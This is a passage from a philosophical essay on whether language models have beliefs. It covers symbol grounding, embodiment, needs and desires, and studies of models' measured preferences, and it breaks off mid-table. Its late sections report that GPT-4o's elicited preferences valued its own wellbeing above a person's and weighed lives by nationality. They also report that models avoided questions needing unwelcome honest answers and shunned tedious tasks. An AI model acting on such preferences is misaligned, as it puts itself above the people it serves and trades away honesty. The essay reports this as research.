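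Harnad's solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. A system that can recognise horses and stripes by sight has a basis for the words "horse" and "stripes". It can then learn from a description that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise the first zebra it sees. So he thought that some words must have their own sensory connection before descriptions can give the other words meaning.

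Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside language.

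This now looks wrong as a prediction about language models, since a current chatbot will give sensible advice about bears and sticks. That is partly because the octopus overheard only two people, whereas a model's training text contains many accounts of bears. Bender and Koller could reply that the chatbot's advice has meaning only for the person who reads it. But on that view the octopus would not understand even if its advice saved her life, so the emergency adds nothing to their argument.

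Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure what the octopus can represent. They say that if it can predict who will say what about a new catapult, it carries information about the catapult, but that the story leaves open whether it has an inner model of one. Cappelen and Dever think we should ignore the octopus because a few theorists' reactions to an odd story count for very little against billions of real conversations in which people find that ChatGPT understands them. This doesn't answer the sceptics, who doubt exactly those impressions, and many people can share an illusion.

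Their other reply is better. Bender and Koller seem to expect anyone who understands a word to be able to pick out what it refers to, but people often can't. Someone who is completely wrong about who Kurt Gödel was can still use his name to talk about him.

### How text connects to the world

Text is causally connected to the things it describes. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the activations of a model trained on it. The link is indirect, but we accept many indirect links as grounds for representation. A barometer's reading represents the coming storm, although neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

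Saul Kripke's theory of names also allows reference to pass through a long chain of speakers. People today can talk about Aristotle because earlier speakers passed his name down from those who knew him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model's words could refer in the same way, as long as the model counts as part of our linguistic community. Millière and Buckner note that Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker she learned it from, and that it isn't clear a model intends anything. Some philosophers reply that a model's design substitutes for the intention, because developers build it to carry on existing usage. Others drop the requirement, since young children seem to refer to people without such intentions.

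Hilary Putnam, whose work inspired many of these replies, rejected this one in advance. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he imagined a machine that converses perfectly about apples but has no sense organs. He admitted that its programmers had seen apples, but thought this connection too weak for its words to refer to apples, because the machine would go on talking the same way if every apple disappeared. A text-only model does differ from a shopper in this respect, but this seems too strict a test of reference. A prisoner who gets no news would also go on talking the same way after apples disappeared, and his words would still refer to apples.

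A model might also work out from a text what kind of world produced it. Physicists inferred the existence of atoms from observable effects, and Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a capable enough model, or octopus, could do something similar with sentences. They admit there is little direct evidence that models form explicit hypotheses of this kind. The best support comes from Shai and colleagues' finding that models trained on the outputs of a hidden process came to represent its hidden states.

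Patel and Pavlick tested GPT-3, a text-only model, on colours as well as directions. They gave it numerical codes for the amounts of red, green and blue in various colours. After seeing examples of only reddish colours with their names, it could match codes to names for blues. It had evidently learned from text how colours are related to one another.

The replies are more convincing together. A causal chain can explain why a model's word "blue" is about blue, but alone it doesn't give the model any grasp of what the word refers to. Structure shows that the model has learned something about blue as well as repeating the word, though structure alone doesn't settle what a representation is about, as the unlabelled town map showed.

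According to Millière and Buckner, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière go further, arguing that a body and images are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the world. Whether it does depends instead on whether learning selected its inner states for tracking facts, which can happen in post-training when raters reward accurate answers. On this view, adding cameras and wheels to a model would not give it representations of the world if its training never rewarded getting the world right.

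### Thought without any senses

On these replies, a thinker needs some input from the world, and text provides it. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues that a being could think with no input at all. Such a being, which he calls a pure thinker, has never been able to sense anything, including its own body, and has no mental imagery. He is attacking the claim that, necessarily, anyone who thinks at a time *t* was able to sense at *t* or earlier, so a single possible pure thinker would refute it.

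The idea of a thinker without senses is old. In the eleventh century, Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he feels nothing. Avicenna thought the man would still be sure of his own existence. The man isn't quite a thinker without senses, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes. Even Aquinas, who held that human thought depends on the senses, believed that angels could think without them.

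Chalmers imagines an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Such a system seems conceivable, and he holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. One such reason would be a discovery that all thinking involves an underlying state that depends on the senses. In that case, a pure thinker like this one would be impossible.

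He considers several theories that might supply such a reason, including the views that all concepts are partly sensory and that all thinking involves the body or motor action. He finds good support for each theory as a claim about some thinking, but not as a claim about all thinking. For example, the concept *red* may well depend on sight, but *two* probably doesn't depend on any sense.

Critics who think that the senses give concepts their content will deny that they can conceive of Chalmers's system, and say they are only imagining a machine that shuffles symbols, like the man in Searle's room. The argument therefore shifts the burden of proof more than it settles the question, and Chalmers calls his case far from conclusive. He concludes only that a lack of senses wouldn't by itself prevent language models from thinking, and doesn't claim that they are pure thinkers or that they think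 at all.

Even so, being without senses would limit what a being could think about. Chalmers expects that a pure thinker could have thoughts about itself, mathematics, and cause and effect, including the thought that something outside it causes its thoughts. It couldn't think about Barack Obama, because nothing would connect it to him. It also couldn't fully grasp *red* or *dancing*. It would be like Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room.

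If the being can also send and receive text, it can think about Obama after reading that he was president and comes from Hawaii, much as newspaper readers think about people they have never met. It still wouldn't fully grasp *red*, though it could use the word correctly by relying on people who can see. So if Chalmers is right, a text-only model could believe that Paris is the capital of France as well as anyone, but would at best partly understand its belief that tomatoes are red.

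### Acting and finding out

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, then asks a chatbot, and both say Burundi. Shanahan doesn't mind if Alice says casually that both knew, but he thinks only Bob knows it in the full sense. He gives different reasons for denying such knowledge to the bare model and to the chatbot built on it, and none of them is a lack of sensation.

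The bare model only predicts sequences of words, so it is a category mistake to say that it knows where Burundi is. It may have learned that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", just as it has learned that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle". But "Twinkle, twinkle, little" doesn't state a fact, so nobody could know it to be true. In Shanahan's words, the model "has no notion of truth or falsehood, properly speaking".

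Shanahan thinks a chatbot is at least the sort of thing that could have beliefs, but that a simple one "does not properly speaking have beliefs". For him, nothing counts as a belief about the world we share unless the believer can respond properly to evidence from that world. If Alice doubts Bob's answer to a geography question, the two of them can look at a map, ask someone else or travel to the border. A simple chatbot has no way of getting any evidence from the world.

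He is slightly more open to talk of belief when systems have more abilities. He says the word "belief" is "a little less misleading" when a system can consult outside sources and correct itself. He also imagines a system that forms hypotheses about a photograph, checks them, and then undergoes further training so that it stops making false statements. Talk of belief there "would perhaps be less problematic". But most of the image systems he knew of didn't work this way, and one that answered "This is a picture of a dog" might have been responding to a kennel in the picture.

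Shanahan doesn't think a robot body is enough, and he recommends being "just as cautious" about language models connected to robots as about ones without bodies. In a system called SayCan, a language model suggested steps for a robot to take, such as finding a sponge to clean up a spill, while a separate part used the robot's sensors to judge which steps were possible. The language model had still learned from text alone, whereas people learn to talk by doing things together in a world they share.

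Shanahan therefore mainly asks that the world be able to correct a system, which doesn't require a body. The software agents of 2026 partly meet this requirement. When an agent's test fails, the evidence bearing on its opinion of the program comes from the program itself rather than from something a person wrote about it. But the agent still lacks a life among other speakers, which Shanahan thinks is the natural setting for talk of belief.

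Cappelen and Dever think he asks too much, even of a text-only system. They argue that being told something is one way of encountering a fact, and that although text may stand between a model and the world, a person's eyes and ears do too. They also consider the objection that people can check one kind of evidence against another, for instance by touching what they see, whereas a text-only model has only what others have written. They answer that someone who doubts one report can ask for another, and that nobody can compare their evidence with the world without relying on more evidence.

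This is correct but incomplete, because the value of a second report depends on whether it is independent of the first. Suppose a reader starts with even odds on a claim, and that a report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises her credence to 0.8. A second, independent report multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, which raises her credence to about 0.94. If the second writer copied the first, her credence should stay at 0.8. A reader often can't tell whether the second writer copied, but someone who goes to look gets evidence that doesn't depend on what others wrote.

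The ability to act therefore makes beliefs better supported, but it doesn't follow that belief requires that ability. Many people believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda because they read it once, and they will never check.

### Bodily skill as the basis of understanding

Hubert Dreyfus's objection is more fundamental, because he thought understanding depends on knowing how to do things. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he criticised attempts to give computers common sense by writing down facts. To use a fact, a system has to know when it is relevant. If it needs a second fact to determine that, it will need a third to determine when the second is relevant, and so on without end. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this regress because their understanding rests on skills that aren't made up of facts.

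Dreyfus used chairs as an example. They come in so many shapes and materials that no list of features covers them all. People can sit on all of them, but this depends on how human bodies bend and tire. If our knees bent backwards, the chairs we have now would be useless for sitting. Someone with a human body doesn't need to be told this, because she knows how to sit. Dreyfus thought a machine without such a body would lack the understanding that any belief about chairs depends on.

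Sensorimotor enactivists, such as Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, hold that seeing is something people do with their bodies, and that it requires a practical grasp of how things would look from elsewhere. A plate seen from an angle projects an oval shape, but we see it as round because we know, without thinking about it, how its appearance would change if we moved. If concepts such as *round* develop from this kind of skill, a being that had never moved couldn't have them.

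Enactivists often cite an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for some hours each day in a kind of carousel. One kitten in each pair walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then put the kittens on a narrow platform with what looked like a shallow drop on one side and a deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked always stepped down on the shallow side, while the passengers chose each side about equally often.

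The experiment supports the claim that animals need to move in order to learn to guide their movements by sight. That is much narrower than the claim that all thought depends on bodily skill. Dreyfus's regress is also a weaker objection to language models than to the programs he criticised, because a trained model's weights aren't a list of facts with rules for using them. Chalmers suggests that training on a vast amount of text may give a model much of the background understanding that Dreyfus thought machines would lack, although the model would still lack the practical knowledge of how to ride a bicycle.

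### Paralysed people and brains in vats

People who can't move are a test of these requirements, and so is a thought experiment that Putnam made famous. In it, a scientist removes someone's brain, keeps it alive in a vat and connects it to a computer that sends it the signals a body would have sent. When the brain tries to raise a hand, the computer gives it the experience of seeing and feeling a hand go up. The table compares some of these cases with two AI systems.

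| Case | Sensory contact with the world | Action that can reveal mistakes | Bodily skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult who has become completely paralysed | Yes | Only in the past | Acquired before paralysis |
| Brain newly moved to a vat | Only in the past | In the past, and now in a simulation | Acquired before the move |
| Brain that has always been in a vat | Only with a simulation | Only in a simulation | Only in a simulation |
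| Text-only chatbot | Through text at most | Only by asking questions | None |
| Software agent | Through text and images | Yes, on computers | None |

A woman whose brain was moved to a vat last night would still believe that Paris is the capital of France. So belief can't require present contact with the world outside the vat, though it might require past contact. A brain that has always been in a vat is a harder case. Putnam argued that its word "tree" can't refer to real trees, because the brain has never had contact with any. At most, the word refers to the trees in the simulation or to whatever in the computer produces them. But this argument concerns what the brain's thoughts are about, and gives no reason to deny that the brain thinks. If it expects a tree around the next corner and finds none, it seems to have had a false belief about its own surroundings.

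The best test of whether belief requires action is the case of a man with motor neurone disease whom Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues described in 2022. He had lost reliable control even of his eyes, so he could not communicate. Surgeons implanted electrodes in his brain, and he learned to choose letters by using his brain activity to raise or lower the pitch of a tone. He spelled about one character a minute, and his requests included goulash soup. He clearly had beliefs before the electrodes worked. A defender of the requirement can reply that he had acted for most of his life and would have acted again if he could. But then past action or a disposition to act is enough, and belief doesn't require the present ability to do anything.

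People who have never had a certain bodily skill are a better test of Dreyfus's and the enactivists' claims. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) studied people born with missing or severely shortened arms. In eight experiments, the participants could recognise, predict and remember other people's arm and hand movements as well as anyone else, although they had never been able to make such movements. This counts against the idea that understanding an action depends on being able to perform it. Understanding might still require some bodily skill, since the participants could do many other things with their bodies.

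The enactivists Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson respond to the brain-in-a-vat example by arguing that any apparatus able to keep a brain alive and respond correctly to its every signal would do so much of a body's work that it would be a substitute body. If they are right, the body needn't be made of flesh. Cappelen and Dever quote the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks that intelligence needs grounding in some reality but allows that this reality could be simulated. If a simulated reality is enough, even a strict version of the body requirement wouldn't rule out an AI system that learned to control a figure in a virtual world.

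### What blind people know about colour

People who have been blind from birth have never seen colour, so their knowledge of it shows how much someone can learn without the relevant sense. The philosopher John Locke thought a blind person could never have a real idea of scarlet. In a study published in 2019, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked 20 adults blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults, of 20 and 35 people, to sort or compare animals by size, height, shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about everything except colour.

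The pattern of errors suggested that blind participants inferred how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. If they had instead remembered what sighted people told them, colour should have been the easiest of these features to learn, because sighted participants found it the easiest to describe in words.

In a second study, from 2021, blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red. But the two groups had a similar understanding of why things have the colours they do. Both thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars. They also made similar predictions about invented objects and gave similar explanations.

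These results bear on whether belief requires sensory contact, because they show that people can have many true beliefs about colour, and understand how it works, without ever having seen it. They can't show that someone with no senses at all could do this, since blind people can touch and hear, and they learn language from people around them. A text-only model may well have the opposite strengths. It has read many times that bananas are yellow, so getting this right is weak evidence that it understands why two bananas are usually the same colour and two cars often aren't.

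### Comparing models' concepts with people's

Qihui Xu and colleagues made a broader comparison in a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They asked several models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two surveys, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Some ratings were not directly about the senses, such as how pleasant or familiar a thing is. Others were about how much people experience it through each sense, or through actions with a part of the body such as the hand or foot.

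The models' ratings were closest to people's for features that don't involve sensing or moving, less close for sensory features, and least close for motor features. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual features. This suggests that the images helped, although those models differed from the text-only ones in other ways too.

This is good evidence that text alone leaves gaps in a model's grasp of sensory and motor concepts, as Dreyfus and the enactivists would expect. But it supports only what Chalmers calls the weak versions of their theses, since the models did best on the concepts that had least to do with the body. The study also measured how closely models resemble people, not whether they believe anything. An intelligent fish would presumably give unusual ratings for "kick" even if it had beliefs. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones, most of which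 have learned from images, might do better.

### Adding images and robot bodies

Comparing models that are otherwise as similar as possible helps show what images contribute. In an early example given by Chalmers, OpenAI tested versions of GPT-4 with and without images on law exams and other standardised tests, and their scores were usually equal or very close. Yulu Qin, Najoung Kim and colleagues (2025) made a more careful comparison between text-only models and versions of the same models with further training on images. They used text-only questions to test whether the models knew how categories are related, for instance that any scene containing a dog also contains an animal.

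The versions trained on images often answered more of these questions correctly. But when Qin and colleagues examined what the models knew about the categories themselves, they found no significant difference. Training on images seemed to have improved how the models used this knowledge to answer questions, without changing the knowledge much. This is a difficulty for the requirement of sensory contact if the reason for it is that words mean nothing to a model until it has images to connect them with. If that were so, training on images should have changed the models' concepts a great deal, at least for things as visible as dogs.

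Robots provide some evidence about acting and skill. Developers build systems that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements of a robot arm. They usually start with a model already trained on text and images, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Bear Häon and colleagues (2025) looked inside two such systems for activations connected with words such as "slow" and "up". When they strengthened these activations, the robot's movements changed accordingly, in simulation and on a real arm. The systems were therefore using something connected with the words to control how the arm moved.

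This is roughly the reverse of what Dreyfus would have predicted. He thought that understanding words depends on already having skills, but these systems learned the words first and then used what they had learned to acquire a skill. He could reply that they have no real concept of *slow* until the arm starts to move.

However, training on robot control doesn't reliably improve what a model already knows. Nikita Kachaev and colleagues (2025) compared robot systems with the models they were built from, and found that straightforward training on actions degraded their visual representations. A defender of embodiment can fairly object that these systems get their bodies late and practise a narrow range of tasks, such as moving objects around a table. An infant spends a year or more crawling, grasping and falling over before saying much. A fairer test would use a system that learned to move and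 handle things from the start, and learned words from people doing things alongside it.

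## Whether belief requires needs

A robot that learned to handle things before it learned to talk would still differ from an infant in an important way. An infant gets hungry and cold, and it will die if nobody looks after it. Nothing comparable happens to a robot arm that fails to pick up a cup. Some philosophers think this difference prevents machines from believing anything, however well they talk or move. Different people defend different parts of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

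1. Beliefs guide action only together with desires, so a being without desires has no beliefs.
2. A being has desires only if some things matter to it.
3. Things matter only to a being that can fare badly, and only a being with needs can fare badly.
4. Language models have no needs, so they have no beliefs.

A need here is a condition that a system must maintain to keep going, so an animal needs water whether or not it feels thirsty.

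### Belief and desire

A man who believes he is in mortal danger won't run, as Frankish points out, unless he wants to stay alive. The philosopher Frank Ramsey built this dependence into his theory of credence in *Truth and Probability* (1926). He wanted to measure how strongly people believe things by how they act. But what they do also depends on what they want, so his method had to measure both. Suppose that a walker has credence *c* that it will rain. The expected value of an act *a*, such as taking an umbrella, is

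EU(*a*) = *c* × *u*(*a*, rain) + (1 − *c*) × *u*(*a*, dry)

where *u* is how much she values each outcome. If getting wet is worth −10 to her and carrying an umbrella is worth −2, she should take it whenever *c* is above 0.2. If she hardly minds the rain, so that getting wet is worth only −1, she should leave the umbrella at home however sure she is. And if she values every outcome equally, all acts have the same expected value whatever *c* is, so her opinion about the weather can't affect her choice.

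Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) defines belief and desire in terms of each other. On this account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A being with no desires can't meet this definition of belief, because it has no desires for its actions to satisfy. Representationalists can reject the definition and say that a state is a belief because of its role in reasoning, even if that reasoning never leads to action.

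Galen Strawson's weather watchers, from *Mental Reality* (1994), are a counterexample to accounts like Stalnaker's. They stand rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the weather. They notice clouds, expect rain and feel disappointed when it comes, but their constitution gives them no dispositions to behave in any way. Strawson thinks they obviously have beliefs, and if he is right, beliefs don't have to guide action.

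Strawson's weather watchers are less help to someone who thinks that language models have beliefs, because they have desires and feelings, such as the hope for sunshine. To test whether belief requires desire, we would have to take away their hopes as well, leaving creatures that notice the rain and expect it to stop but don't mind either way. It still seems natural to say that these creatures believe it is raining, particularly if they revise forecasts that turn out wrong, but few people will have firm intuitions about such strange creatures.

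In 1983 Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who stopped speaking and barely moved after a stroke damaged part of her frontal lobes. After she recovered, she reported that she had been able to follow conversations but had felt no will to reply because nothing mattered. It would be odd to say that she stopped believing that Paris was the capital of France and started again when she recovered, so a person can apparently lose most of her motivation and keep her beliefs. But she had cared about things before the stroke, and her body still needed food, so the case doesn't show that a being that had never cared about anything could have beliefs.

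People also believe many things that make no difference to them. Most people who know that Henry VIII had six wives will never use the fact. Such examples show that a belief doesn't have to serve any desire or need, but they leave open whether a believer must have some desires. Someone who came to want a history prize would find the fact about Henry useful. A sceptic who denies that a language model believes Paris is the capital of France therefore has to argue that nothing makes a difference to the model, not just that the location of the capital doesn't.

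### Caring and staying alive

In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He thought that understanding ordinary stories often requires knowing what it is like to have something at stake. Suppose a boy breaks a vase, lets his friend take the blame and can't look at the friend the next day. To understand why, a reader has to know what shame is, and Haugeland doubted that anyone could know this without having some self-respect to lose.

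Current language models can explain the boy's behaviour well. Someone who agrees with Haugeland can say that the models do so without understanding it, by drawing on what people have written about shame. But that person then needs a reason other than the failures of machines to think that understanding requires caring.

Margaret Boden's essay *Robot Says: Whatever* (2018) connects caring with needs. Living things have to satisfy their needs to go on existing, and she thinks it makes no sense to attribute needs to artefacts. A program can pursue a goal without caring whether it reaches it. Computers need electricity, which could be an objection to her view, but a computer that loses power can usually carry on when the power returns, whereas an animal that goes without food for too long can't. A language model also does nothing to secure its electricity supply, although a newborn baby can't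 find its own food either.

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Hans Jonas gave a reason why being alive matters. Unlike a stone, which lasts by remaining the same matter, an organism lasts only by constantly exchanging matter with its surroundings. Because its existence depends on what it does, he thought, it has a concern for its own continuation. Jonas used this idea against theorists who compared purposes in animals to feedback in machines. A torpedo can correct its course towards a ship, but the purpose belongs to the people who fired it, because nothing is at stake for the torpedo.

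In *Mind in Life* (2007), Evan Thompson develops this idea using bacteria that swim towards sugar. Sugar has the same chemical structure whether or not anything is alive, but it is food only for organisms that can live on it. Thompson calls this "sense-making", by which he means that an organism's needs make things around it significant. (Sensorimotor enactivists, by contrast, start from skilled movement rather than from life.)

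In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out a gap in such accounts. They consider only whether an organism keeps itself alive, which is all-or-nothing, so they don't explain how conditions can be better or worse for it while it lives. He therefore added that an organism must be adaptive, meaning that it can register when it is heading towards the limits of what it can survive and change what it is doing before it reaches them.

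A bacterium such as *E. coli* has needs and adapts to some extent, but it doesn't seem to have beliefs. It swims fairly straight for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Its receptors in effect compare the concentration of a chemical now with what it was a few seconds earlier. The bacterium tumbles less often when the concentration of something attractive is rising, so it drifts towards sugar. Biologists can explain all this without saying that it believes there is sugar ahead, and it can't use information about sugar for anything except to control when it tumbles. In the 1960s Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it can't digest. This looks a bit like a false belief, but the bacterium has no way to discover the mistake.

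A bacterium has needs but no beliefs, because it doesn't store facts, combine them or apply them to new problems. Needs are therefore not enough for belief. Jonas and Thompson can accept this, because they claim that minds depend on needs, not that everything with needs has beliefs. But language models do store facts, combine them and apply them to new problems, at least some of the time. If these abilities are what allow an organism with needs to have beliefs, the sceptic has to explain why they can't do the same for a system without needs.

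### Whether desires depend on needs

Cappelen and Dever are much more confident that ChatGPT knows things than they are in any philosophical theory about desire or wellbeing. So if beliefs require desires, they conclude that ChatGPT has desires, rather than that it lacks beliefs. If desires require that things can go well or badly for whoever has them, they are willing to conclude that things can go well or badly for ChatGPT. They say ChatGPT wants to answer questions, so training it on misinformation would make its "life" go worse, though perhaps only very slightly.

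Someone who finds it more obvious that nothing can go badly for a chatbot will draw the opposite conclusion from the same premises. Cappelen and Dever also asked Claude whether it had other wants, and it listed five, including wanting to correct its mistakes. Its answer is weak evidence of wants, because a model trained on human writing and rewarded for being helpful might well give such an answer even if it wanted nothing.

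Their reply to a related argument is more persuasive. Some philosophers say that desiring something involves being disposed to take pleasure in the thought that it has happened, and that models can't feel pleasure. Cappelen and Dever answer that people can have dispassionate desires. Dever, for example, wants to run another 50-kilometre race but takes no pleasure in the thought of having run it.

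The weakest part of the sceptic's argument is the move from desires to needs. People want many things they don't need, including some that are bad for them. A hunger striker wants a prisoner released more than she wants to eat. A dying man may want his granddaughter to do well in a career that will begin after his death, when he will have no needs. The sceptic can reply that such desires grow out of more basic ones, since only creatures that once had to find food and avoid danger could come to care about prisoners or careers. That may be how desires developed in animals, but it doesn't show that they couldn't develop in another way, such as through training.

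Frankish agrees with much of the argument but rejects its conclusion. He thinks people have needs because they are self-sustaining, self-replicating and social creatures, and that chatbots have none. Yet he credits chatbots with many beliefs and with the desire to play the chat game. He calls them "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", where "conative" refers to desires and goals. If a single desire without a need behind it is enough for belief, then a chatbot's lack of needs makes it a strange believer but doesn't prevent it from having beliefs.

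### Giving a machine needs

Frankish suggests that people who want to build human-like intelligence should start with social robots that have their own needs, and teach them language only later. A method from neuroscience shows how a machine could learn from something like a need. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer decides which outcomes earn a reward, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, 2014) instead derives rewards from the state of the system's body.

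Suppose that a system has a temperature *h* and a set point *h*\*, the temperature at which it works best. In a simple version of the theory, its drive is the squared distance from the set point, and the reward for an action is the amount by which the action reduces the drive:

*D*(*h*) = (*h*\* − *h*)²

*r*ₜ = *D*(*h*ₜ) − *D*(*h*ₜ₊₁)

If the set point is 37 degrees, moving from 39 to 38 reduces the drive from 4 to 1, which gives a reward of 3. Moving from 38 to 37 gives a reward of only 1, and moving from 37 to 36 gives a reward of -1. The value of cooling by one degree therefore depends on the system's current temperature, much as the value of a glass of water depends on how thirsty someone is.

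It might seem that such a system would overheat itself on purpose to earn the reward for cooling down. Going from 37 to 39 costs 4, however, and coming back earns only 4. Learning systems usually also give less weight to later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, the round trip is worth −4 + 0.9 × 4 = −0.4. More generally, the total reward over time is

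Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ = *D*(*h*₀) − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ*D*(*h*ₜ₊₁)

The system can't change the starting drive *D*(*h*₀), so it gets the most reward by keeping its later drives low. A system that seeks these rewards will therefore also keep itself stable, which is the main result Keramati and Gutkin proved.

A system like this would have a use for beliefs. If it learned that a certain room was hot, it could avoid the room before its own temperature rose. But it is doubtful that the system would need anything. A programmer could run these equations on a laptop, and nothing would overheat if the temperature variable reached 50. She could also rename the variable "score" without changing what the program did. The method alone therefore gives the system a number to control, but not a condition it must maintain to keep working.

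In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose connecting the number to something real by building robots from soft materials that can tear or wear out. The robots would have sensors spread through their bodies and be designed to regulate their own condition. Such a robot would stop working if it let its readings drift too far, so it would have needs as defined above. This suggests that Boden was wrong to rule out needs for all artefacts. Jonas might object that the robot's parts would last for years if someone switched it off, whereas most animals soon die if their metabolism stops. But tardigrades, which are tiny animals, can dry out and survive for years with almost no metabolism, so living things may not always differ from machines in this way.

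Even if vulnerability gives a robot needs, it is less clear that it determines whether the robot has beliefs. Suppose two soft robots run the same software. One has working sensors in its skin. Engineers have disconnected the other's sensors and feed it simulated readings, while they keep its real body in perfect condition whatever it does. Both robots say that a bridge is unsafe, conclude that a lorry shouldn't use it and refuse to cross. If belief required a robot to keep itself going through its own regulation, only the first could believe that the bridge was unsafe, and the engineers could give the second robot beliefs by reconnecting its sensors. This is hard to accept, because reconnecting them wouldn't change how the robot reasons.

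A defender of the argument could say that the second robot has beliefs because its design comes from robots that really were vulnerable. But this makes the requirement much weaker, because a being with no needs now could then have beliefs. Someone might even argue that language models meet the weaker requirement indirectly, since they learned from text written by people with needs.

### What language models seem to want

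Today's language models don't have bodies of the kind Man and Damasio describe. A data centre has to keep its chips cool, but the model running on them does nothing to regulate their temperature. A model might still want things if desires don't require needs. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an interpretationist approach to this possibility in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), looking for the desires that would best explain what the chatbot does.

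One desire a language model might have is to predict the next word, since pre-training rewards that. Frankish thinks this description would be almost useless to an observer. To predict ChatGPT's answers about Balzac's wedding, the observer would have to credit it with extremely detailed beliefs about sequences of words. It is much easier to assume that ChatGPT wants to give good answers.

Researchers have also tried to measure models' preferences directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of wording.

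They then checked whether a single scale of value could explain each model's choices. Their formula gives every outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ([μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)])

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. With invented figures, if *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model will choose *x* about 84% of the time. This resembles Smolin and Wilder's attempt to explain many answers with one hidden credence, but here the hidden numbers measure value.

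The scale fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in under 1%. They also tended to value a gamble at roughly the average value of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option that ranked highest on the scale more than 60% of the time.

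Some of the preferences were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The second result isn't evidence that GPT-4o can fare badly, because the model was choosing between descriptions, one of which mentioned its wellbeing. A novelist could make similar choices on behalf of a selfish robot character.

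The models in this study also lost nothing by giving one answer rather than another. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as alphabetizing 10 or 20 items. They were more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, even when both tasks required the same amount of writing. The difference was larger in more capable models.

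In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. This feature lowered a question's rating by 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to models choosing the question only about 14% of the time. Nearly all the models liked "leisure" questions best. The researchers had let models write about anything they liked, then constructed these questions to lead to similar texts. The preference may therefore only mean that models choose prompts whose answers they were already likely to write.

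Wang and colleagues confirmed that more capable models have stronger and more coherent preferences. They argue that training objectives can't easily explain several of these preferences, including a dislike of tedious work, since developers often reward models for doing such work. The models could have picked up this dislike from the many complaints about boring jobs in their training text. The behaviour would still meet part of Stalnaker's definition of desire, because the models act in ways that spare them tedious work. But there is no sign that the dislike is based on a need, since a model that sorts 160 items is no worse off afterwards than one that sorts 80.

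### Preferences that don't motivate

If a model's rankings of outcomes express desires, they ought to affect its behaviour when it can help bring those outcomes about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first measured the models' preferences on four subjects, including policies and saving lives in different countries. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, so the rankings were as coherent as Mazeika and colleagues had reported.

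The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model had ranked highly, and the other named one it had ranked low. Other language models judged the two pieces of work without knowing which prompt had produced each.

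| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the work |
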